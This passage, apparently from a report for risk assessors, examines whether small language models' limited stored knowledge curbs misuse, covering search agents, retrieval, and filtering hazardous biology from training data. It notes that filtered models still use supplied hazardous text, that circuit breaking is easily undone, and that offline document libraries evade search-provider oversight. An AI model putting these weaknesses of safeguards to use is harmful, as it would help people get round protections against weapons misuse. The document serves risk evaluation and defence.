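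The trend extends to models far too large for a laptop. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a 276-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as the company's earlier Inkling, which has 975 billion. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) announced the release on 4 December of Qwen 4, another family of models for personal devices. Any list of the best small models is likely to be out of date by the time an assessor finishes testing a single model on it.

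### Leaked questions, narrow training and mixed tests

Leaked questions can inflate reasoning scores as well as closed-book ones. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that leaks could distort their density figures, and that some developers tune their models too closely to popular benchmarks. BestHub's *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus*, a secondhand summary, gives an R² of 0.953 for the density trend on a filtered version of MMLU, compared with 0.934 originally. This is weak reassurance because a closer fit shows that growth was steadier but doesn't show that it was equally fast.

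New problems are a better check for memorization. Yang and colleagues entered Nanbeige4.1-3B's programs in five recent weekly contests on LeetCode, a programming practice site that tests submissions automatically. The model solved 17 of the 20 problems, compared with 10 for Qwen3-32B and 11 for Qwen3-4B. With only 20 problems, Qwen3-4B's narrow lead over Qwen3-32B could easily be luck. But Nanbeige4.1-3B's lead is much bigger, and the model also did well on the 2026 AIME problems. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain both results.

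New contest problems still resemble old ones, however, and a model can become very good at a type of problem through practice. Mathematics and programming suit such practice especially well because software can easily check the answers and reward correct ones. Progress in these subjects may not carry over to planning an experiment or working out why one failed, where checking an answer can take days in a laboratory.

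Yang and colleagues say most small models have uneven abilities, with those trained for reasoning often struggling with long tasks and those trained for code or tool use often lacking general reasoning. Their own earlier model, for example, beat Qwen3-32B by almost 14 points in science but trailed it by about 10 points in programming and 3.5 in tool use. Testing only its science would have led someone to badly overestimate its other abilities. Nanbeige4.1-3B is more balanced, which shows that a model with 3 billion parameters doesn't have to be so uneven.

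An assessor therefore has to test the kind of reasoning that a hazard requires. In 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with about 40 times as many parameters as Nanbeige4.1-3B, was far below experts at debugging laboratory protocols. Newer small models may do better, but their mathematics scores can't show that. Programming tests are more relevant to cyberattacks, although solving a short contest problem is much easier to check and repeat than working through an unfamiliar network.

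Another difficulty is that some benchmarks test both facts and reasoning. Xiao and colleagues describe MMLU as knowledge-intensive, yet the density they calculated from MMLU alone also doubled about every three months. This seems to conflict with the finding that models of a given size haven't learned more facts. A likely explanation is that even small models tend to know the basic facts of the widely taught subjects MMLU covers, and that good reasoning can help them rule out wrong options in its multiple-choice questions.

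A model may reason soundly but still fail a difficult science question because it lacks one fact. Nanbeige4.1-3B and the much larger Qwen models all score below 14 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but those scores don't show whether the models lacked the necessary facts or reasoned poorly. A fault-finding test such as OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench comes closer to measuring reasoning alone, though the model still needs enough background knowledge to understand what each step was supposed to do.

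## Testing whether search and tools replace stored facts

To find out how far looking things up can make good a small model's missing facts, an assessor can put the same questions to the model three times: closed-book, open-book with the right passage supplied, and with a search tool that the model has to operate for itself. (OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss with web browsing were of this last kind.)

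### Three scores for the same questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each asking what year the designer of a little-known lighthouse died. An imaginary small model answers 10 correctly with no passage or tools, 85 with a passage that names the designer and gives the year of death, and 50 with only a search tool.

The 75-point gap between the closed-book and open-book scores measures missing facts, since the model can answer those questions once it has the text. Search recovers 40 of those points. The other 35, which separate the search score from the open-book score, are mostly failures to find the text. The model gets the last 15 questions wrong even when it is given text containing the answer, so those are failures to use the text.

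The search log helps distinguish failures to find a fact from failures to use it. To answer one of these questions, the model has to look up the lighthouse, find the designer's name and then look up the designer. It fails to find the fact if it stops after the first search and guesses a year, and fails to use it if it opens the right biography but reports the year of birth. Some of the 35 points will come from failures to use the fact, since a long web page is harder to read than a passage chosen by a specialist.

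Real models can lose far more accuracy in searching for documents than in reading them. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 of them with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Student annotators checked that the collection held the evidence for each answer, an average of six documents per question. With the right documents supplied, Qwen3-32B answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly, and 50 of its 139 errors came from documents too long to fit into its input. When it had to search the collection, it answered only 10 per cent correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 35 per cent, so the gap between the two models grew from 10 points to 25.

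Qwen3-32B averaged only 0.94 searches per question, even though it was instructed to use the search tool. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model of similar total size that its developers had trained for this kind of work, averaged 30 searches with the same tool and answered 51 per cent of the questions, according to Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentIR*. Tongyi DeepResearch wasn't relying on stored facts, since it answered only 4.6 per cent of the same questions when Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, gave it no tools. With a better search system, it reached 80 per cent.

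### Using a passage once it is there

Researchers were already studying when retrieval helps before search agents became common. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues examined how the benefit depends on the popularity of the person or thing a question is about. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) found that retrieval generally raised accuracy, especially for smaller models. Even Flan-T5-small, which is tiny by today's standards, answered 78.1 per cent of questions correctly when it had the right passage.

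A more recent experiment seems to contradict this. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave models passages containing the answers to questions they had answered incorrectly from memory. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered only 14.6 per cent of them correctly. When given passages, it also got wrong 42 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly from memory. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family that it could ignore unhelpful text made almost no difference.

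If that were typical, retrieval would be of little use to a small model, but the set-up probably explains much of the result. The experiment used models from 2024, run at 4 bits per parameter. The scoring accepted only exact matches, and counting longer or partly matching answers would have raised the score from 14.6 to about 21. Most importantly, Pandey chose passages because they contained the words of the answer. A 100-word passage can contain "1932" but be unrelated to the lighthouse in question, in which case it may be reasonable for a model to ignore it. Half the questions also came from HotpotQA, where answers depend on combining facts from different Wikipedia articles.

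A specialist should check that each passage used for the open-book score supports the answer. Comparing results question by question is also useful, because a model given passages can lose answers it already knew. A model that gains 30 answers and loses 8 has the same net gain as one that gains 22 and loses none, but the first model is easier to mislead.

### Small models that search too little

*Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller models in the Qwen3 family searched less than larger ones, although one would expect a model that knows less to look things up more. Given a search tool and questions from HotpotQA, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 3.02 searches per question, the 8-billion model 2.84, and the 1.7-billion model 1.72.

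One question was which country the director of the film *The Great Silence* was born in. The large model searched for the director, found Sergio Corbucci, searched for his birthplace and answered Italy. The small one wrote that it needed to search but never did. It named a different director, repeatedly questioned its own answers, and finally wrote that Corbucci sounded Spanish. In other cases the small models formatted the search request incorrectly, so no search took place.

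The usual remedy is distillation, training a small model on records of a large one doing the task. Liu and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter model answer 18,000 HotpotQA questions and trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on its successful attempts. The small model's score on 500 new questions rose only from 42.3 to 47.9, against 60.3 for the large model. (The scores give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.) The large model had sometimes answered from memory, and the small one had learned to do the same without having stored the facts. Among 66 questions that the large model got right and the distilled one got wrong, 33 involved the small model relying on a wrong stored fact or treating what it had found as doubtful, and 23 involved too little searching or poor search results. Sixteen involved both.

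Liu and colleagues then kept only the records in which the large model had looked everything up, and discarded any with phrases such as "I remember". Trained on these records, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 2.47 searches and scored 57.6 on HotpotQA, less than three points behind a model almost 19 times its size.

They also tested whether the small model could safely skip some searches. When each model answered from memory instead of searching for the 5 per cent of queries it was most confident about, the small model's score fell by 4.8 points and the large model's by only 0.3. At 10 per cent, the losses were 15.0 and 0.6 points. A small model is evidently a poor judge of what it knows, so letting it choose when to search is a bad idea.

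Always searching helped much less on harder questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, the trained model scored 10.0 and the large model 21.0. Ordinary distillation had already brought the trained model to 10.1, so the extra searching added nothing.

In a further experiment, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was given the evidence that the large model had gathered, and it answered 74.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Liu and colleagues describe this as an improvement from 47.9 per cent, but the two figures come from different questions. The 47.9 per cent is the distilled model's score on the 500 HotpotQA questions. The 74.7 per cent comes from 926 questions, drawn from HotpotQA and a similar set, that the large model had already answered correctly and that were probably easier than average. There is no score for the small model searching for itself on those 926 questions, so it is unclear how much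 the evidence helped. Still, the small model failed about a quarter of them even with evidence that had been enough for the large one.

In all the search runs, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, also condensed the retrieved documents into one to three sentences before the model under test received them. Someone running only the 1.7-billion-parameter model on a laptop wouldn't have those summaries. An assessor should check whether a "small" search agent relies on a larger model and, if so, repeat the test without it.

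### Search agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters

In 2026, developers have gone further and trained small models to search for hundreds of steps. The table compares four of them with larger models on the original BrowseComp, which uses the live web. Most of the scores come from *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The scores for Nanbeige4.1-3B and Qwen3-32B come from *Nanbeige 4.1-3B*, and the Gemini score comes from *SearchArt* (2026).

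| Model | Parameters | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.1-3B | 3 billion | 19.1% |
| AgentCPM-Explore-4B | 4 billion | 24.1% |
| RE-TRAC-4B | 4 billion | 30.0% |
| Marco-DeepResearch-8B | 8 billion | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, with tools | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30 billion | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | 85.9% |

Small differences in this table mean little. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* reports a score of 25.0 for AgentCPM-Explore-4B instead of 24.1, and *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, notes that its BrowseComp scores are not strictly comparable because the surrounding software differed between models. The large differences are harder to dismiss. All four small agents beat Qwen3-32B by a wide margin, and the best of them scores a little under half as high as DeepSeek-V3.2.

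Training accounts for most of Nanbeige4.1-3B's improvement at search. Its developers started from recently updated Wikipedia articles, followed chains of connections between their subjects and had a language model write a question about each chain. They then recorded agents answering these questions. Another model judged every step, and bad steps earned no credit. Training the previous Nanbeige model on this material alone raised its BrowseComp score from 0.8 to 14.4 per cent. The developers have published the questions and records, so others can train models on them.

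Much of Marco's score comes from persistence, which takes more time but doesn't change the model's parameters. The agent can make up to 600 tool calls on one question. When it gets stuck, it wipes its notes and starts again. When it has a candidate answer, it checks the answer and can keep looking for others. On a sample of 200 questions, restarts raised its score from 17.3 to 23.7 per cent, and checking raised it to 32.3 per cent.

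Small models without such training remain very poor at this. In *Seer*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on 200 BrowseComp questions in November. Qwen3.5-4B scored 1.0 per cent, while models from the same family with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters scored 2.5 and 34.5 per cent. Qwen3.5-4B does well on GPQA-Diamond, so a model can be good at science reasoning and still search poorly. Zhou and colleagues then added two helper models of 9 billion parameters each, one to predict what a proposed search would return and the other to judge how promising the result would be. With up to 32 proposals to choose from at each step, the 4-billion and 9-billion models being tested reached 7.0 and 9.5 per cent, but they still relied on a 397-billion-parameter model to extract the relevant text from every page they visited.

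Training for search does not always work so well. *CAFE* (2026) reports that it raised an older 7-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus only from 4.4 to 7.7 per cent. Still, as with reasoning, the specialised agents in the table are a better guide than a new small model's own score at release to what someone could turn it into.

### What retrieval does not supply

Searching well takes some prior knowledge. In *AgentIR*, Chen and colleagues describe an agent looking for a musician whose style of music has a "euphoric finale" and whose country joined the European Union in 1995. The agent guessed from stored knowledge that the style was progressive house and the country was Sweden, Finland or Austria, which narrowed the search a great deal. An ordinary search tool that received only the agent's query, "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", returned pages about video game studios.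 A model with little background in a specialist field would make fewer good guesses. But it can pick up some of the vocabulary as it reads, and a small model usually knows the textbook basics, so limited background makes searching harder but not impossible.

A better search tool makes up for some of the missing knowledge. For the same musician question, a tool that also took the agent's reasoning as input correctly inferred what the agent was looking for. Across BrowseComp-Plus, that tool, which uses a model with only 4 billion parameters, raised Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy to 68 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for plain keyword matching.

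Noticing that a source is wrong is more difficult. Liu and colleagues' always-search instructions tell the model to accept whatever it finds as accurate. Surprisingly, the training still made the small model more robust. When unrelated documents misled the summarizing model into giving false information, the trained model's score fell by 4.8 points, compared with 15.3 for the untrained model and 18.7 for the distilled one. But a careful reader can notice that the documents in that test were irrelevant. It is harder to spot a source that is on the right subject but mistaken, and *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* found that most models struggled to answer correctly when given incorrect passages.

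Marco's checking of its own answers works partly because each BrowseComp question lists several clues, and a candidate answer either fits all of them or doesn't. Someone trying to find out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing has no such list, and two plausible sources may conflict.

Small weaknesses compound when a question requires several facts. Suppose a large model finds and correctly uses any one fact 95 per cent of the time, and a small model 80 per cent. If the steps are independent, the large model answers about 90 per cent of two-fact questions correctly and the small model 64 per cent. With six facts, roughly the number of documents behind a BrowseComp-Plus question, the rates fall to about 74 and 26 per cent. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean version of the test, gives examples of agents failing on such questions because they start in the wrong direction, fail to connect two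 sources, pick the wrong result or lose track of what they have already established.

Search cannot find tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, or unpublished procedures like those behind OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. A larger model would not have these stored either.

### Live search and a stored library

Most search agents depend on outside companies. Nanbeige4.1-3B's developers, for example, tested it with one commercial service to search the web and another to extract text from pages. Companies like these receive the agent's queries or the addresses of the pages it reads, so they could in principle notice a worrying pattern and cut off access. That would restore some of the oversight a developer gives up by publishing a model.

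If the agent searches documents stored on the user's own disk, no search provider sees the queries. Such a library is easy to store. The 100,000 documents in BrowseComp-Plus take up about 3.2 gigabytes as plain text. Vuong and colleagues also used ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents with 400 billion tokens. At about four characters per token, its text would take up about 1.6 terabytes without a search index, which fits on an external hard drive. A smaller library may not need an index. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes agents that search a collection with ordinary command-line tools.

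Such a library can work better than the live web if it contains the right documents. Tongyi DeepResearch, running in its own software, scored 43.4 per cent on BrowseComp with live search and 65.7 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus with the stored collection. The comparison is biased towards the library, because Chen and colleagues built the collection around the questions and dropped any question whose evidence they couldn't find.

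Results are weaker with larger and more general libraries. Vuong and colleagues' best system built around the same model scored 80.1 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, but 28.4 per cent on questions to be answered from 6 million Wikipedia articles and 45.6 per cent on questions to be answered from ClimbMix. Each test used different questions (only 57 for ClimbMix), so library size alone can't explain the drop. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by adding nearly 10 million unrelated documents to the BrowseComp-Plus collection. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4 to 7.1 per cent with the best search tool but rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per cent with keyword matching.

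Whether the library covers the subject matters more. Pandey searched a sample of about 2 per cent of English Wikipedia for the answers to 500 questions about obscure subjects, and no search method found any of them. Someone building a private library therefore has to know roughly which documents to collect, and collect them before losing access to the web. This may not be very hard for a well-defined field, because someone could download its literature in bulk without revealing any particular question. An assessor should run the search test both ways and not count on search companies to stop misuse of a model that works offline.

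### How much of the gap closes

The always-search experiment gives the clearest measure because it tested the same two sizes of model on seven sets of questions. Both models could search throughout, so the table shows the gap that remains between them even with retrieval. The last column gives the share of that gap removed by training the small model to search.

| Questions | 1.7B, untrained | 1.7B, trained to search | 32B | Share of gap closed |
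|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 50.6 | 70.6 | 73.1 | 89% |
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 57.6 | 60.3 | 85% |
| MuSiQue | 22.9 | 29.2 | 32.5 | 66% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 39.8 | 58.5 | 69.9 | 62% |
| Frames | 15.2 | 25.2 | 36.6 | 47% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 3.2 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 38% |
| LongSeAL | 9.0 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 24% |

In the first four sets, where questions join a few facts in an orderly chain, the small model makes up between 60% and 90% of the difference. In the last three, which require longer and less predictable research, it makes up less than half.

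Among small models, the larger ones do better. On GAIA, a set of practical research questions for AI assistants, Nanbeige4.1-3B scored 69.9 per cent, almost level with Tongyi DeepResearch at 70.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, its score rose from 12.6 per cent without tools to 22.3 with them. The developers blocked the website Hugging Face, which hosts many test sets. The large model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 40.8 with tools, so even with search the small model got little more than half the large one's score.

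If one or two searches will find a published fact, an assessor should assume that a small model's limited storage offers almost no protection. Size still makes a substantial difference for questions that require piecing together many specialist sources, though a 4-billion-parameter agent can still answer 30 per cent of BrowseComp. These harder questions matter more for misuse, because easy lookups add little uplift over a search engine. Within about a year, small agents went from answering almost none of the harder questions to answering between a fifth and a third of them.

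## Checking what leaving hazardous material out of training achieves

A large model usually knows more than a small one and also reasons better, so comparing them can't show how much missing knowledge matters on its own. A developer can come closest to testing this by training two models of the same size in the same way, but leaving one subject out of the second model's training text. If the two reason about equally well, any difference in how they handle that subject should come from the missing knowledge.

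A model trained on data filtered for safety is much like a small model that reasons well. Both can reason about a specialist field without storing many of its facts. The filtered model may have more serious gaps, because a small model usually retains the textbook basics of a subject and a thorough filter can remove some of those too.

### Training with and without flagged biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran this experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more scientific papers and practice questions. The models had the same size, design and training settings, so EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the non-profit research group that led the work, treats the differences between them as effects of the data.

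The filter had up to two stages. Software first searched every document for about 6,000 technical terms typical of papers on hazardous biology, and flagged any document with at least two of them. This caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but when the test included ordinary web pages, only 44 per cent of the flagged documents were relevant. In the second stage, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

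The "strong" filter used only the first stage and dropped every document it flagged, removing 8 per cent of the web documents and 9 per cent of those in the final part. The "weak" filter did the same with the web documents but added the second stage for the final part, where it dropped only 5 per cent. Even using both stages throughout increased the computation required by less than 1 per cent.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Many of the original questions can be answered correctly from the options alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three larger models got at least half right when they saw only the options. O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions. One leaves out the 405 questions that all three models got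 right this way. The other hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both versions.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazard-related, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
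| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag (how a situation continues) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filters removed nearly all of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. With the options shown, they removed 42 to 50 per cent of it. General scores hardly changed, apart from the weak filter's 7-point gain on LAMBADA. That gain probably means little, because LAMBADA scores are unstable. They rose by 8 to 10 points when O'Brien and colleagues gave two of the models extra training on multiple-choice questions. After that training, the two models still differed by about 10 points on the hazard questions, so a lack of training on the format doesn't explain the filtered model's low score.

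The missing knowledge was also hard to restore by further training, although EleutherAI doesn't claim that the protection is permanent.

However, these models were weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once they scored above 50 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio questions, and did not give them the kind of post-training that makes VibeThinker-3B or Nanbeige4.1-3B good at mathematics. None of the general tests requires a long chain of reasoning. The filtered and unfiltered models were therefore about equally able, but at a low level. A model that reasons better might have worked out more of what the filter removed.

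Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, a loss of a third of the model's lead over guessing, with no significant drop on general tests. The strong filter in the other experiment removed 46 per cent of the lead on the original, unedited WMDP-Bio questions, so the two results are closer than the raw scores suggest. O'Brien also describes them as similar in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*.

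The Anthropic experiment gives another reason to test the trained model as well as the filter. Of the classifiers Chen and colleagues tried, one was best at recognising hazardous documents in a test set written by a language model. But when they added it to their chosen filter as a second check, the trained model's hazard score went up slightly. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

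### The same questions with the passage supplied

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models could use the facts they lacked when those facts were supplied. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Each question had to have a single correct answer that experts would know without the abstract. It also had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial for one who had it. The models answered the questions both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book).

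The filtered models did little better than guessing when they answered from memory, but they did well when given the abstract, scoring nearly as high as the unfiltered model did with the same abstract. EleutherAI suggests that a small gap remained because a model does best when it can combine the text it is given with what it already knows.

Models that lack the facts of a subject can evidently still read about it. The filter had selected documents by the subject's technical vocabulary, yet the models could still follow abstracts full of it. This partly settles the doubt about whether a model that knows little about a field can use what it looks up, since it can when one passage states the fact plainly.

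But the open-book test was easy by design. Suppose an abstract reports that a species of moss grew twice as fast under green light, and the question is which colour of light doubled its growth. Someone who has never heard of the moss can copy the answer, but might not know whether the study was sound or what it implies for a different moss. EleutherAI compares the test to a search that always finds the right page and nothing misleading, which small search agents often fail to do.

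O'Brien and colleagues add that a person could use such a search tool directly, so the model probably gives little uplift on questions this easy.

An assessor can make the open-book test harder by choosing passages that contain the necessary facts but require the model to infer the answer. If a filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered one on those questions than on the easy ones, background knowledge helps with more than recall.

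Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them resist answering even the open-book questions, which supplied the abstracts. Circuit breaking is a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal calculations when it processes hazardous text. It is much easier to undo than filtering, so it offers little lasting protection once anyone can alter the parameters.

### Filtering at different model sizes

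Two studies from 2026 repeated the comparison across a range of sizes, although their largest language models were smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter models from 2025. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous material because they could not afford to train models large enough to show a difference on a test of real hazards.

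After the researchers dropped whole documents from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they instead removed only the medical words and kept the rest of each document, the figure fell to less than one seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse in other subjects. Both methods had more effect on larger models.

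Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, filtered ones fell further behind unfiltered ones on the specialist subjects left out, which included virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, but stayed close on everything else.

This is probably because a larger model learns more about a rare subject when its training data covers it, so filtering removes more knowledge. A very small model would learn little of the specialist material even without a filter. The model with 6.9 billion parameters had clearly learned enough for filtering to make a difference, which fits the earlier estimate that a model of a few billion parameters has ample room for a specialist field. An assessor therefore can't assume that a model that runs on a laptop is too small for filtering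 to matter.

The durability of filtering may also depend on model size. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that predict protein sequences instead of words. Reversing the effect of filtering took more computation in larger models, both in total and as a share of the original training. The amount was modest even for the largest, and they conclude that the safeguard is not durable. It is unclear whether language models follow the same trend, since Maiwald and colleagues note that the increase as a share of original training runs contrary to what Rathi and Radford found in language models.

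### Halving the biology in gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is the main evidence that leaving hazardous material out of training can achieve very little. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI roughly halved several of the model's biology datasets. It also filtered out harmful text, especially on hazardous biology, using filters it had developed for an earlier model, GPT-4o.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scores about the same on general tests such as GPQA and AIME. They used versions of both models that no longer refused to answer. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, so the researchers expected it to do better in biology, but it did not. The biology scores of gpt-oss were in line with its general ability.

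Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini gives weaker evidence than comparing two models that differ only in their data. OpenAI developed them as separate products, and their other differences could have hidden a modest loss. Some of OpenAI's biology tests also depend heavily on reasoning, so losing facts might not lower the scores much. A large loss should still have been visible.

Wallace and colleagues find it reassuring that, if removing half the biology data barely hurt the model's performance, adding more back might not make it much more capable.

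### Partial and thorough removal

Halving the material on a subject has a very different effect from removing it, because a model learns a fact only if the fact appears often enough in the training text. Suppose a fact must appear 50 times for the model to learn it, and three facts appear 10, 80 and 1,000 times in the full text. The model learns the second and third. After halving, the facts appear 5, 40 and 500 times, and the model still learns the third. A filter that removes 98 per cent of the appearances leaves the most common fact with 20, so the model learns none of them.

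By a rough calculation, halving how often a model sees each fact might have only a small effect. Under the relationship Gu and colleagues found between a model's size and how often it needs to see a fact to learn it, seeing every fact half as often has the same effect as shrinking the model to 55 per cent of its size. On Li's fitted line for general knowledge, a model that much smaller scores about 4 points lower. That difference would be hard to detect between two models that already differ in other ways.

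Which text is removed matters more than how much. In the final part of training, the weak filter removed about half as many documents as the strong one, but the hazard scores were similar. OpenAI, by contrast, halved whole biology datasets without singling out the rare specialist facts in them. It also used a more selective filter for hazardous text, but Wallace and colleagues don't report that filter's effect separately.

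A model can also learn a surprising amount from the small amounts of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English web pages that quoted occasional French sentences. A filter that checks whole documents must either discard such pages or let the French through. To limit the damage from missed documents, Roland and colleagues add a small block of parameters for each sensitive subject, steer most of what the model learns about that subject into it, and then delete the block. When only some of the sensitive text had labels, this removed the unwanted ability far better than filtering did.

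It also lets a developer keep the full model for trusted users. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with one fixed set of capabilities.

Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly weakens a model in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the hazard. If a developer keeps those subjects in the training data, a model that reasons well may be able to infer some of the hazardous material that was removed.

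It is hard to say why the results disagree, because the models also differed in how well they reasoned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues thoroughly removed a subject from the training data of models that reasoned poorly, while OpenAI removed only part of a subject from that of a model that reasoned well. The most informative test for a small model released today would combine thorough removal with strong reasoning, but nobody has published one yet. Until someone does, the large effect in *Deep Ignorance* is best treated as a result about recall.

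Filtering should also work better for some hazards than others. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it suits precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as producing abusive text. By the same reasoning, filtering should do less to prevent cyberattacks, because much of the skill they require comes from ordinary programming. Roland and colleagues filtered out cybersecurity material, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject, not whether it could attack a computer system.

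An assessor should not give a small model much credit just because its developer reports filtering the training data. In 2025, EleutherAI found that none of the companies reporting this had described their methods, how much they removed or what difference it made. Many small models, including VibeThinker-3B, are also built on models that someone else pre-trained, so their developers could not filter the pre-training data. The assessor can still test the finished model with closed-book questions about the hazard and compare its score with those of other models of the same size.

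## Judging a small model's misuse risk from the results

By this point an assessor knows what the hazard requires, what the model has stored, how well it reasons and how much search helps it. People who agree on all of these results can still reach different verdicts, because they may disagree about whether a small model's missing facts make misuse any harder.

### Three positions on what size protects against

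The argument that small size is a safeguard against knowledge-heavy hazards runs as follows:

1. A small model stores fewer rare facts than a large one, and better training has hardly changed this.
2. Some hazards require many rare facts.
3. A person who lacks those facts has to get them from the model.
4. A small model therefore gives that person much less help than a large one would.

Li's measurements support the claim about storage, although Li was estimating the sizes of closed models, not assessing misuse. OpenAI also accepts the claim. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model answers 16.8 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly and the smaller one 6.7 per cent, which OpenAI explains by saying that smaller models have less world knowledge. OpenAI ran its tests for severe hazards only on the larger model, which makes sense if the smaller one can be no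 more dangerous. A milder version of the argument is that small models reach any given level of danger later than large ones, so their size at least delays the danger.

The weak point is the claim that the person depends on the model for facts. Those who think retrieval removes the protection reject this claim, arguing that the necessary facts are already in print and that a small model can find and use them. If all of that is true, storage hardly matters and the risk depends on reasoning. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people who work on policy, leans toward this view. It warns that a model trained without hazardous text can still use that text when someone supplies it.

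There is fairly good evidence that small models can use a supplied passage, but the evidence that search makes up for size is mixed, even among medium-sized models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models shrank from 4.0 points to 1.7 when both had tools. But in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), search raised a 26-billion-parameter model from 8.7 to 17.2 per cent and a 31-billion-parameter model from 19.5 to 26.5, so the gap only narrowed from 10.8 points to 9.3.

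On a third view, a model's small size limits misuse only where the necessary facts are rare, scattered or unpublished. Search finds only published facts, and small models fall further behind large ones as the number of sources grows. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) implies something similar. It accepts web search as a baseline for unskilled attackers, but for skilled ones it also recommends comparing a model's output with textbooks and technical documents not on the open internet. O'Brien and colleagues limit their warning about retrieval to information that is easy to search for.

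This view fits the search results best, except that facts nobody has written down are just as unavailable to large models. Size matters when a large model has stored something from its training data that a small one would have to look up, such as a detail in an old book or a result spread over several papers.

### What developers report about small models

Ideally, a developer's own report would give a small model's score on hazardous chemistry and biology. Google came close to providing this in *Gemma 2* (2024) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). It gave both generations of models multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a separate test on chemical hazards, and concluded that their knowledge was low. Google also tested Gemma 2 on hacking puzzles. The 27-billion-parameter version did much better on the easier ones than an older 7-billion-parameter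 programming model, so hacking skill evidently rose despite low knowledge of weapons.

The Gemma 4 report gives no such result for chemistry or biology. Its safety section covers policies on content such as hate speech and dangerous instructions, and Google DeepMind reports very few violations at any model size. Those results measure how the models respond to requests, not the knowledge stored in them. Google DeepMind also states that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as its closed Gemini models, so it may have tested hazardous knowledge without publishing the scores. Without those scores, we can't assume that "low" still applies, because the models have improved so much. Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4 per cent on GPQA-Diamond and Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3, partly because the newer model can generate reasoning before answering.

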